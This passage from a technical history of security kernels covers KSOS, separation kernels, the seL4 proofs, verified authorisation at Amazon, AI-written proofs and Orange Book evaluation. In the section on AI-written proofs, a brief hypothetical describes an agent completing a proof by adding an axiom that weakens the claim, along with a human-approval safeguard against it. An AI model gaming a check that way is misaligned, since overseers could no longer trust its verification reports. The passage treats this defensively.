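Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981) shows how functions returned to the kernel. The designers had planned to handle terminals mostly outside the kernel, found this too slow, and moved more and more of the work inside. They also added features such as asynchronous input and output, which lets a program keep running during a transfer. Several of these additions were useful, but the report calls the result "an already too complex operating system".

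### Trusted processes

Some everyday services cannot obey Bell and LaPadula's rules. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) gives the example of a print spooler, which keeps copies of files waiting for the printer.

Suppose Umar, who has no clearance, prints a file called *menu*. If the system labels all waiting copies Top Secret, Umar cannot check the status of his own print job. The system therefore labels his copy Unclassified, while the spooler runs at Top Secret so that it can read everyone's files. The spooler has to delete the copy after printing it, but deleting an Unclassified file while running at Top Secret is writing down, which the star property forbids. The usual answer was to make the spooler a trusted process and exempt it from the rule.

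Backup has a similar problem, since a program that restores files has to write at every level. Login must set each user's identity and level correctly. A program can be critical to security even if it has no exemption from the kernel's rules. The KSOS editor for users' clearances worked within those rules, but an error in it could give Umar a Top Secret clearance.

KSOS grouped such programs as "non-kernel security-related software", which made up over half of the software written for the system, more than the kernel and the emulator combined. Not every program in the group had special privileges (the mail program had none), but measuring KSOS by the size of its kernel would still have left out most of the code that affected security.

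The arrangement did have an advantage over ordinary Unix, whose "superuser" can run any program without restriction. KSOS gave particular privileges to particular programs and limited who could run them. For example, the backup program could read every file, but an operator could not run a text editor with that privilege.

The privileged programs still needed checking, but they received less of it than the kernel. Ford Aerospace reported that it had verified a version of the kernel's specification against the security model, but none of the specifications for the other security software. Some of that software had no formal specification. Rushby argued that the difficulty went deeper, because the Bell–LaPadula model allowed for trusted processes but gave no rule for deciding when a process deserved trust, so nobody knew exactly what to prove about them.

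The difficulty was worst in the Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Messages could travel up freely, but a security officer had to approve each one going down. The designers built the Guard on the KSOS kernel, which allowed information to flow only upwards, so trusted processes had to bypass the kernel to do the job the Guard was built for. Verifying these processes took far more resources than planned, and Rushby doubted that the kernel had made the system any easier to verify.

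### A kernel that only separates

Rushby traced the trouble to the idea that one kernel should enforce one policy on the whole system. A print spooler and a file system need different rules. He proposed that designers start by imagining a separate computer for each user and each service, with only the necessary wires between them.

In this imaginary system, Sarah and Umar each have a private machine with a line to a shared file server. The machines have no other connection, so a hostile program on Sarah's machine can reach Umar only through the file server. The file server enforces the rules about security levels. A print server has different rules. It must put the right classification on each cover page, keep jobs separate, and ask the file server to delete copies it has printed. Reviewers can state and check each server's rules separately and ignore the software on the users' machines.

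A "separation kernel" then lets all these machines share one processor. It simulates each of them as a virtual machine, which Rushby called a regime, and provides only the planned channels between regimes. It implements neither clearances nor files. No regime should be able to distinguish the shared computer from a private one.

Rushby's main example was a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. A "red" component handles readable messages from the computer, and a "black" component handles the network. Readable messages must go through an encryption unit on their way from red to black. But black also needs unencrypted addresses, so a second channel bypasses encryption. A small program called the censor checks that only properly formed address information uses the bypass.

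The red software can be large and unverified, because it can reach the network only through the encryption unit or the censor. The separation kernel and the censor are the only software that anyone has to check for security. The censor reduces leaks through the bypass to an acceptable rate but doesn't stop them completely, since hostile red software could still encode a little data in well-formed addresses.

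Rushby suggested checking the kernel by "cutting the wires". If two regimes communicate through a shared object X, the reviewer replaces it with two unconnected objects, X1 for the sender and X2 for the receiver. If the reviewer can then show that the regimes are completely isolated, X must have been the only channel between them.

A kernel of this type already existed. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had built the Secure User Environment for the PDP-11/34. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, or 10 kilobytes, including its data. It stayed small by leaving out a great deal:

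- It ran a fixed set of programs, each in a fixed region of memory.
- It did no scheduling, and each program kept the processor until it chose to give it up.
- It banned direct memory access by devices and permanently assigned each device to one regime, which then ran its own driver.

These restrictions suit an encryption device better than a computer where people log in and start new programs. Rushby recommended the approach mainly for small, special-purpose systems. Buyers of general-purpose systems usually wanted compatibility with an existing system, which made a radical redesign hard to adopt.

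He also expected sceptics to object that nobody can check the components independently because they interact. For example, the print server needs special services from the file server, and both rely on the login service to identify users. Rushby replied that a conventional system has the same interactions but hides them in general exemptions from the rules. "The print server may delete copies that it has printed" is easier to check than "the spooler may ignore the star property". This is a good argument for making the interactions explicit, but somebody still has to show that the components' separate rules together enforce the policy for the whole system.

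Separation also does not remove the code that enforces the policy. A file server for several security levels is a substantial program, and it belongs to the trusted computing base wherever it runs. Separation reduces the work of checking because the server can be checked on its own, as with the three modules of ten decisions.

Sharing a processor also has effects that a simple model of memory leaves out. Rushby's conditions cover the machine's states and outputs, but not how long operations take. In the Secure User Environment, a program with access to a clock could measure how long another had kept the processor, and the two could use the delay as a signal. Attacks like Spectre exploit caches, which separate computers don't share.

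*A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) extended the design by giving each kind of resource its own reference validation mechanism above the separation layer. The monitor then consists of several small programs and the layer that keeps them apart, instead of one large kernel.

### Sizes today

Modern systems differ widely in how much code they run with full privilege. A hypervisor divides one computer among several operating systems. A microkernel provides only basic services, such as address spaces, scheduling and messages between programs. The sizes below are approximate because they depend on the version and what one counts.

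| System | Lines of source code | What else may need trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | More than 40 million | Programs that run with administrator's rights |
| Xen hypervisor | Hundreds of thousands | A privileged virtual machine, usually running Linux, that manages the others |
| seL4 microkernel | About 10,000 | Drivers, file servers and other services outside the kernel |

The Linux figure exaggerates the difference. Most of the code supports processors and devices that a given computer doesn't have, so each machine runs only a fraction of it. But that fraction is still typically far larger than the 54,000 lines that the MIT group considered overwhelming to audit. Xen's own code is much smaller, but a complete Linux system usually controls the devices and the other virtual machines, so an evaluator has to count much of Linux as well.

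The seL4 figure leaves out services that Linux runs inside its kernel. If Sarah and Umar share a file server on seL4, that server has to keep *plan* from Umar, so it counts as trusted. If each has a private file server and a private disk, a flaw in Umar's server cannot expose Sarah's files. The microkernel's small size is most valuable when the designer arranges the rest of the system this way. The small size also allowed seL4's developers to prove their kernel correct, which nobody has done for Linux.

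### The cost in speed

Moving code out of the kernel can slow a system down because programs then have to cross a protection boundary to use it. KSOS was supposed to run at least half as fast as Unix, but its developers reported much lower speeds. Ford Aerospace found it about ten times slower, while Nagle put its speed at about a quarter of that of a comparable Unix system.

The KSOS kernel alone took only about 1.5 times as long as Unix to do equivalent work. Much of the delay came from the emulator, since both it and the kernel might have to process a single Unix request. The machine's limited memory slowed KSOS further. Nagle thought KSOS would have run at about half the speed of Unix on a machine without that limit, and he believed many military users would have accepted that speed.

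The Multics experiments were more encouraging. Outside the kernel, the linker ran somewhat slower, for reasons the group thought it could fix, and name management ran somewhat faster. A preliminary version of the new login service was about 3 percent slower. The group concluded that a secure system need not be slower, although it never finished the trial of its new two-layer process manager.

How much a small kernel slows the system depends heavily on how quickly it can pass messages between programs. In 1993, Jochen Liedtke showed that his L4 microkernel could do this 10 to 20 times faster than other microkernels of the time (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016, *L4 microkernels*). Four years later, Liedtke and colleagues in Dresden ran Linux as an ordinary program on top of L4 and measured a throughput loss of only 5 to 10 percent.

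On a fairly recent Intel processor, seL4, a descendant of L4, can deliver a short message to another program and return the reply in roughly 1,000 processor cycles. For a service that handles 10,000 requests a second, these messages would take 0.25% of the time of a processor that runs 4 billion cycles a second. At a million requests a second, they would take 25%. Designers can reduce this time by putting many requests in shared memory and crossing the boundary between programs once per batch. Linux's io_uring does the same with system calls, which is why its requests bypass the filters at the system call boundary.

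## Proving that the monitor enforces its policy

A small monitor can be analysed completely, but being small does not prove it correct. The usual proof takes the induction that Bell and LaPadula used on their model and applies it to the monitor itself.

### A monitor with three operations

In the two-user example, Sarah works at Secret, Umar works at Unclassified, and nobody can change a level. The state of this toy monitor consists of a matrix *M*, which holds each user's rights to each file, and a set *A*, which holds the accesses currently open. An entry (*u*, *f*, *x*) in *A* means that user *u* has file *f* open for *x*, which is either "read" or "write". As in the Bell–LaPadula model, writing includes reading.

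- **read(*u*, *f*):** if "read" is in *M*[*u*, *f*] and level(*u*) ≥ class(*f*), add (*u*, *f*, read) to *A*.
- **write(*u*, *f*):** if "write" is in *M*[*u*, *f*] and level(*u*) = class(*f*), add (*u*, *f*, write) to *A*.
- **grant(*u*, *v*, *f*, *x*):** if "own" is in *M*[*u*, *f*], add *x* to *M*[*v*, *f*].

If the test fails, the operation changes nothing.

An invariant is a statement that holds in every reachable state. The invariant here has three parts, which must hold for every (*u*, *f*, *x*) in *A*:

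1. level(*u*) ≥ class(*f*), so nobody reads up.
2. If *x* is "write", then class(*f*) ≥ level(*u*), so nobody writes down.
3. *x* is in *M*[*u*, *f*], so the matrix permits every open access.

At the start *A* is empty, so nothing violates the invariant. We then assume that all three parts hold in some state and run one operation.

Read adds at most one access and doesn't change the levels or the matrix, so the accesses that were already open still satisfy the invariant. Any new access satisfies parts 1 and 3 because read tests those conditions before opening it, and part 2 doesn't apply to reading. The argument for write is the same, except that write's test for equal levels establishes both part 1 and part 2. Grant opens no accesses and can only add rights to the matrix, so every open access is still permitted. By induction, the invariant holds in every reachable state.

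Suppose a programmer then makes sharing more convenient by having grant also open the file for the new user. To prove part 1, we would need level(*v*) ≥ class(*f*). But the operation checks only that *u* owns the file, which implies nothing about *v*'s level, so we can't complete the proof. The missing step also reveals an attack. Sarah, who owns *plan*, grants Umar the right to read it, and Umar then has a Secret file open. A tester who tried sharing only between users with the same clearance would have missed the problem.

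The proof covers only what the invariant states. A monitor that refused every request would satisfy all three parts. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the general task as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that system *M* has property *P* in environment *E*. (Here *M* is the whole system, not the matrix.) The proof assumes that *E* and *P* are the right descriptions. For the toy monitor, *E* includes the assumptions that users can open files only through these operations and that nothing else can alter the matrix or *A*. These are Anderson's first two requirements, which a proof of this kind assumes unless someone extends it to cover them.

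### How the work grows

Three parts and three operations give nine proof obligations, besides the initial state. In general, *k* invariants and *n* operations give *k* × *n* obligations. An operation that revokes a right would add three more. The third proof would fail unless the operation also closed the file, because the user might still have it open. Linux's developers faced the same problem with files that programs had mapped into memory.

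A real program needs many invariants that are not part of the policy. If the matrix is a table in memory, the proof has to show that every index stays inside the table and that no other data overlaps the table. Each new data structure adds invariants like these, and every operation has to preserve them. If *k* and *n* both double when a program doubles in size, the number of obligations quadruples. Many of them are trivial, as they were for grant, so the count overstates the work.

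In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its formal statement. They had earlier found that effort grows in proportion to the size of the proof, so a statement twice as long should take about four times the effort to prove. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from the seL4 microkernel and the two largest software proofs in a public archive. All the proofs used the proof checker Isabelle, so the relationship may differ for other tools.

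If effort does grow with the square of size, splitting a system into modules reduces it. A specification of size *s* takes about *s*² effort, but *m* modules of size *s*/*m* take only *m* × (*s*/*m*)² = *s*²/*m*. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls this saving highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the single one. The functions of a minimal kernel also depend on one another too closely to be split up much.

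Splitting a system into small components works better above the kernel. Heiser's group at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) also develops LionsOS, an operating system of small programs that run on seL4. Since seL4 enforces the boundaries between components, people can verify each one separately. Most components in Heiser's example system have fewer than 500 lines of code. One network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be finished in 2027.

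### From a specification to machine code

The toy proof is about operations written in mathematical notation, but processors run machine code. A refinement proof connects the two by showing that an abstract description allows everything the concrete program can do.

Suppose a C program stores the matrix as an array of bytes, with one bit for each right. The proof first defines a C state as matching an abstract one if the bit for each right *x* is 1 exactly when *x* is in *M*[*u*, *f*]. It then shows that running grant in any two matching states gives matching results, because setting a bit in the array corresponds to adding a right to the matrix. But if the C code accepts a file number beyond the end of the array, it may set a bit in some other data, such as Umar's clearance. No abstract operation does that, so the proof fails until the programmer adds a bounds check. Once every operation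 matches, a safety property of the abstract operations also holds for the C program.

The developers of seL4 linked four descriptions of their kernel in this way:

1. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does.
2. The executable model adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code implements the model.
4. The binary is what the processor runs.

People guided the proofs that connect the first three, and Isabelle checked every step. For the last link, an automatic tool checks that the binary has the same meaning as the C code. This removes the compiler, GCC, from the trusted computing base and rules out any trap door of Thompson's kind that would alter the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group behind seL4, the tool works if the compiler uses moderate optimisation.

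When Klein and colleagues described the proof in *seL4* (2010), the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The team had finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved theorem in Isabelle. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* records this as the first machine-checked proof of a kernel's code. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of C. With the tools and libraries the team had to build first, the total is about 20 person-years, the figure that *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines as the team added properties and types of processor.

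The team's 2009 conference paper lists 160 bugs found in the step from the executable model to C. Testing and early use had found only 16 of them. Most of the 160 were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel whose C code matches its specification can still be insecure, because the specification may allow something it shouldn't. Heiser notes that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, since the expectations are informal. The seL4 team therefore stated particular security properties and proved that the specification has them. Open Secura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* defines integrity as no write without authority and confidentiality as no read without authority.

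To use these theorems, a system builder describes which component has authority over which others. Suppose Sarah's program may use the memory that holds *plan*, and Umar's may not. By the integrity theorem, no series of kernel calls by Umar's program can change that memory. Integrity is a safety property, so by refinement it also holds for the C code.

Confidentiality is defined by comparing two runs that differ only in whether *plan* contains "attack" or "wait". If Umar's program has no authority to learn about *plan*, it must observe the same thing in both runs. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce a rule like this by watching one run at a time, but a proof can reason about all the runs together.

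Ordinary refinement does not preserve confidentiality. Suppose the specification lets a kernel call return either of two error codes. The C code could read *plan* and return the first code for "attack" and the second for "wait". Each run would match the specification, yet Umar would learn the secret. A proof of confidentiality must therefore rule out any free choice in the specification whose result Umar could observe.

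Both theorems assume that the builder has assigned capabilities as intended. If Umar's program starts with a capability for the memory that holds *plan*, even a correct kernel will let it read *plan*. For one configuration, the developers have also verified the program that sets up the components and their capabilities from the builder's description.

### What the seL4 proofs cover in 2026

Each seL4 proof applies to one configuration on one type of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the Foundation's more recent news, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A dash means these pages list no finished proof.

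| Configuration | C matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 (ordinary PCs) | yes | – | – | – |
| Real-time version on RISC-V | yes | – | – | – |

A "yes" can have exceptions. For example, the x86 proof leaves out the "fast path", an optimised route for common messages. Two of the results are new, and both come from Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification. Heiser was still waiting for the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm in March 2026, and Proofcraft finished it later that year. It also verified the C code of the real-time version, which limits how much processor time each program can use.

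All the proofs rest on assumptions:

| The proofs assume that | If this is false |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as specified | An attack such as Rowhammer can change the kernel's data |
| The assembly code is correct, including cache maintenance and switching between programs | The kernel can crash, or one program can affect another's registers |
| The boot code sets up the kernel correctly | The kernel starts in a state the proofs don't cover |
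| Devices cannot write to protected memory | A network card can overwrite the kernel |
| The kernel runs on one processor core | Two cores can interfere with each other |
| Debugging and profiling features are off | Unverified code runs inside the kernel |

The confidentiality theorem also covers only the channels in its model, which include the kernel's own storage but not timing. It therefore does not cover a program that measures how its neighbour's activity affects the cache. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards closing this gap.

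In July 2026, two of the assumptions about assembly code turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw on 32-bit Arm that had been in every earlier version. A program could map a page of memory, remove the page table that held the mapping, and then ask the kernel to do cache maintenance on the page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so the processor faulted and the whole system crashed. The second flaw, on both 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, could let one program overwrite a register value that another was about to read.

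Both flaws affected verified configurations. Heiser had written four months earlier that the verification ruled out kernel crashes, though he had also said that it depended on its assumptions. The proof was still mathematically valid, because it had assumed that cache maintenance worked. The most serious flaw in the same release let an attacker run any code in kernel mode, but it was in an unverified x86 configuration.

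For the next release, the developers audited code in the verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. They fixed several more issues, some of which Anthropic had reported. The seL4 Foundation recommends concentrating manual checking on its list of assumptions, and the July flaws support that advice.

### Verified decisions at Amazon

A proof can also cover only the part of a monitor that decides. Amazon Web Services, for example, has a central authorisation engine that its many cloud services call. The engine receives a request *q* and a set of policies and returns an answer:

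> decide(*q*, policies) = allow, if at least one policy permits *q* and no policy forbids it; otherwise deny

The real rules are more complicated because several kinds of policy can apply to one request. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2025) describes how Amazon replaced an authorization engine that handled a billion calls a second. Over four years, the team wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and compiled it to Java. Customers depended on the old engine's actual behavior, so proving that the new one met a new specification would not have been enough. The team compared the two engines on 10¹⁵ real requests before switching over in 2024. The new engine was also three times as fast.

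Amazon's policy language Cedar has a looser link between proof and program. Its developers modeled the language in Lean, another proof checker, and proved, for example, that a policy forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The developers run both versions on large numbers of random inputs and look for differences. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), by Disselkoen and colleagues, the proofs exposed four bugs and the random testing 21 more. The testing is strong evidence that the Rust program follows the model, but it isn't a refinement proof.

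Neither proof establishes complete mediation. A file server that calls a verified engine can still have a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error and open a different file from the one the engine checked. Someone may add a backup feature to the server and forget to call the engine. The server might also send the engine its own identity instead of Umar's, which would make it a confused deputy. The engine's theorem still holds in all three cases. To judge a claim of "formally verified authorisation", a reader also needs to know which code calls the engine, what information it passes, and what forces it to enforce the engine's decision.

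The seL4 proofs cover more of this because a program on seL4 can reach the kernel's objects only through kernel calls or the page tables that the kernel sets up. But if the file server runs on seL4, the server itself has to control access to its files, so the same questions apply to it.

### Proofs that AI systems write

When a proof of 8,500 lines of C took 11 person-years, few projects could justify one. AI systems have since greatly reduced the work a proof takes. In an early test on seL4, GPT-4 proved 27 percent of 340 selected theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run locally, and it proved 52 percent of a different set of 660. They gave it the relevant definitions and lemmas, so it did not have to find them in the project. As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave an example of an seL4 theorem that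 Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 struggled with, though human experts had proved it in three steps.

Agents did better, because they could run the proof checker, read its error messages and try again. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that proved 12 lemmas about memory management code in Linux. A few months later, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) reported that Claude Code had proved part of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. People guided it but wrote none of the formal proof. By October, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents had proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for program verification, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

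The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help verify its 6,657 lines in 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. They proved their theorem about the binary, using a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The proof also covers much that seL4's proofs assume, including the boot code, the assembly code that switches between programs, devices that write directly to memory, and several cores running at once.

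One part of the proof shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel. It is an induction like the one for the toy monitor. The invariant is that, among other things, the processor is in user mode, the page table maps only the program's own memory, and any fault or interrupt will go to the kernel's handler. The proof shows that after any instruction the processor might run next, either the invariant still holds or control has passed to the handler.

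The first version of this invariant, that the processor core was awake, was false because RISC-V has an instruction that lets a user program put the core to sleep. This was harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, and the researchers corrected the invariant.

Another step of the proof shows that a malicious program file can't crash the kernel by specifying a memory range that reaches an address the kernel has already used. The kernel would crash if it tried to use that address again, but it would run out of physical memory first, because it has to allocate physical pages for all the lower addresses in the range.

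The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official RISC-V model. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, which is ten times the ratio for the original seL4 proof. People don't have to read it, because the Rocq proof checker verifies it.

The theorem is weaker than seL4's in other respects. It doesn't show that one process cannot learn another's data. xv6 also has no user accounts or file permissions, so it has no access matrix to enforce. The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen when someone types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. The theorem's one access rule is that an unverified program in xv6's sandbox cannot modify any file unless it inherited access to a file that was already open.

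### Writing the right specification

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to plan the xv6 proof and were heavily involved in designing its specifications. Their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of their long paper. Agents are much better at proving a given statement than at working out what the statement should be.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building whole verified programs, found that the best agent satisfied more than 80 percent of the individual specifications but failed to find the invariants that different parts of a program had to share. In the toy monitor, this would be like being able to prove that read is correct given the three-part invariant, but being unable to come up with the invariant.

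An experiment on finding bugs supports the same conclusion. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs and asked it to find them by attempting informal proofs of correctness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code should obey, but only eight when it had to infer the rule. With ordinary code review, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs, but that would have helped it in both cases.

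Some specifications are easy to write because they suit almost any program. Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report from October 2026. Claude built the specifications from the libraries' existing tests. Specifying that code doesn't crash takes little knowledge of what the code is for, but specifying that only the right people can read a file requires knowing who those people are. The VeriContest work doesn't show whether its low costs will carry over to specifications that people write from scratch for a particular customer.

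An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can make a mistake in the specification that the proof won't reveal. This happened with SafeJIT, a verified program that translates other programs into machine code as they run. The agent that wrote the proofs also wrote the model of how a process behaves, and *SafeJIT* (2026) traces both of the project's reported bugs to that model. The proof checker had accepted the proofs because they followed correctly from the model, even though the model was wrong.

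An agent can also finish a proof by weakening the claim. If asked to verify the faulty grant operation, it could add an axiom that every user's level dominates every file's. The proof would then succeed, but Umar could still read *plan*. The procedure in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) guards against this by forbidding agents to edit specifications, axioms or the program while they work on proofs. If an agent needs such a change, a human has to approve it.

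A builder can check a specification in several ways, each of which can reveal errors but can't prove the specification right. The builder can derive consequences that are easy to read, such as the rule about "hello world", or compare the specification with a working system, as Amazon did. The builder can also look for an obviously bad system that satisfies the specification, which is how McLean came up with System Z. It also helps to run the program and see that it does something useful, since a monitor that refuses everything can satisfy a safety property.

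### How large is "small enough" now?

Anderson gave no figure for "small enough", and the practical limit depends on how much work a proof takes. In mathematics, the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents working in parallel wrote a machine-checked proof that closely follows Andrew Wiles's original.

Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of that theorem long before, and it is short. The abstract specification of seL4, by contrast, had about 4,900 lines in 2009, more than half as many as the C code. Somebody has to read a specification like that and decide whether it describes a secure system. Making proofs easier lets people verify more code, but it does much less to increase how much specification they can understand.

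xv6 compiles to 8,725 instructions. GCOS III, which Anderson's panel thought far too large to analyse, had around 250,000, or 29 times as many. If proof effort grows with the square of size, verifying GCOS III would take about 820 times as much work as verifying xv6. If its developers could divide it into independent modules about the size of xv6, it would take 29 times as much. Both figures are only rough illustrations, because instructions on the two machines differ and nobody knows how well a system like GCOS III could be divided.

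Many agents can share the work of writing proofs. In SafeJIT, the proof of each function depends only on the specifications of the functions it calls, so different agents could write the proofs in any order. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for Fermat's Last Theorem, with theorem statements and proofs in separate files. Computing power may become a constraint, because some individual proofs in SafeJIT took tens of minutes of processor time to check. The SafeJIT agents spent considerable effort making the checks faster.

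Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, points out that seL4's proofs must change whenever its code does. This matters even more for a system like Linux, which changes constantly. If agents can repair proofs with little effort, developers could change a verified monitor more often, but someone would have to review every change to the specification.

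## Evaluating a finished monitor and what it still lets through

Buyers of a monitor usually lack the time, skills and source code to check it themselves, and the manufacturer benefits from a favorable evaluation. The US Defense Department therefore set up a government evaluator, which opened in January 1981 and later became the National Computer Security Center.

Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who proposed the centre, wanted manufacturers to build secure systems for ordinary customers. He planned to put the centre in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, because he thought the secrecy of the National Security Agency (NSA) would get in the way. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, told Walker he would go to the President to prevent that. The centre became a separate unit within the NSA. Its criteria, the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983, and a revised edition followed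 in December 1985.

### What the Orange Book required

The Orange Book defined seven classes, from D (little or no protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Systems in the C classes let owners decide who could use their files. The B classes and A1 also enforced security levels, much as in the Bell–LaPadula model. The evaluators rated only the product, so whoever installed it still had to judge whether it suited the users and data at their site.

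The top three classes differed mainly in the evidence they required:

| | B2 | B3 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Largely independent modules, with protection-critical code kept apart | Also layered and simple, with non-critical code removed | As B3 |
| Specification | Formal policy model and an accurate description of the interface in words | As B2 | Also a formal specification of the design |
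| Proof | The model is consistent with its axioms | Also a convincing argument that the description fits the model | Also formal and informal proof that the specification fits the model, and a mapping from specification to code |
| Covert channels | Search for storage channels and estimate their speed | Search for timing channels too | Use formal methods in the search |
| Penetration testing | "Relatively resistant", with all known flaws fixed | "Resistant", with no design flaws and only a few coding flaws | As B3 |
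| Control of changes | Track changes to specifications, code and tests, and compare each new version with the last | As B2 | Also cover hardware and firmware, guard the master copies, and check that customers receive exact copies |

A1 had the same security features as B3 but gave customers better reasons to believe that those features worked.

The testing team for an A1 system needed at least three people. Together they had to devise at least 25 attacks of their own, and each had to spend at least 50 hours at the machine. They had the source code and specifications, which gave them a large advantage over most tiger teams. But the minimum total of 150 hours was enough only to sample the behaviour of even a small kernel, so a high rating depended mostly on the system's structure and the arguments about it.

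The Orange Book states Anderson's third requirement in several forms. Its rationale chapter quotes the requirement in full. The definition of B3 repeats all three requirements but shortens the third to "small enough to be subjected to analysis and tests", omitting the words about assured completeness. A later passage includes those words but replaces small size with "sufficiently simple organization and complexity". None of these passages gives a maximum number of lines of code.

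Below B3, the book allowed a trusted computing base that was too large or complex to meet the third requirement. In the lower classes, the base could include most of the operating system, so test results were the best available evidence. A B2 developer had to explain how the system implemented the reference monitor and why nobody could bypass it, but did not have to remove code unrelated to protection. A B2 rating therefore doesn't establish that a system met all of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

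### Proving the design but not the code

The formal proof for A1 covered the specification but not the code. The developer only had to show informally which part of the specification each piece of code implemented. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, objected in 1985 that a verified design was "unworthy of trust until the running program has been shown to implement the design". They particularly criticized projects in which two teams worked separately, one on the code and the other on the specifications.

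Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the practice. He argued that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, so looking for flaws in the design brings the quickest benefit. He added that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, the manufacturer would be selling a version several releases newer.

Because proving code correct took so much skilled labor, the Orange Book left it for a future class above A1. That class was never added. Experience with one early project suggested that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At four lines a day, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take 2,500 working days, or more than 11 person-years. The estimate held up well, since the seL4 team later spent 11 person-years on a slightly smaller kernel.

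### SCOMP, the first A1 system

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) came out of an Air Force project that began in 1975 to design hardware better suited to a security kernel. It combined the Level 6 minicomputer with the protection module that checked devices' memory accesses. According to *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*, Honeywell asked for an evaluation in the last quarter of fiscal year 1982, about a year before the government published the criteria. The evaluators' report, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, found that the system met every requirement of class A1.

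Benzel (1984), in *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, called SCOMP the first commercially available operating system with formal verification. That verification covered less than seL4's, because it proved properties of the specification rather than the code. The tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so the analysts did many parts by hand.

Honeywell's project went further than KSOS, whose developers had verified only the kernel's specification. *Trusted software verification* (Benzel and Tavilla, 1985) describes the verification of SCOMP's trusted software as well. Benzel and Tavilla had less earlier work to draw on, because most researchers had studied only kernels.

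SCOMP and its successors, the XTS series, found a lasting but narrow use, largely in guards that pass information between networks with different classifications.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation tried to reach A1 while letting customers keep their software. Its VAX security kernel, begun in 1981, was a hypervisor that divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines. Each could run one of Digital's standard operating systems, VMS or Ultrix, at its own security level. The kernel had just under 50,000 lines of code, and it ran well enough that its developers did much of their work on it.

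Customers began trying the kernel in 1989, but Digital cancelled it in 1990, before the evaluation was complete. The builders gave commercial rather than technical reasons: too few customers were ready to order the system, and US export controls on high-assurance products made foreign sales uncertain. More than 20 years later, in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) were still drawing on the kernel's approach to access control, layering, minimisation and verification.

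### What high assurance cost

The most detailed public accounts for this kind of work come from a third project, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK). Honeywell and then Secure Computing Corporation built it for the government to meet or exceed A1. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) puts the project's cost from 1987 to 1992 at about $23 million.

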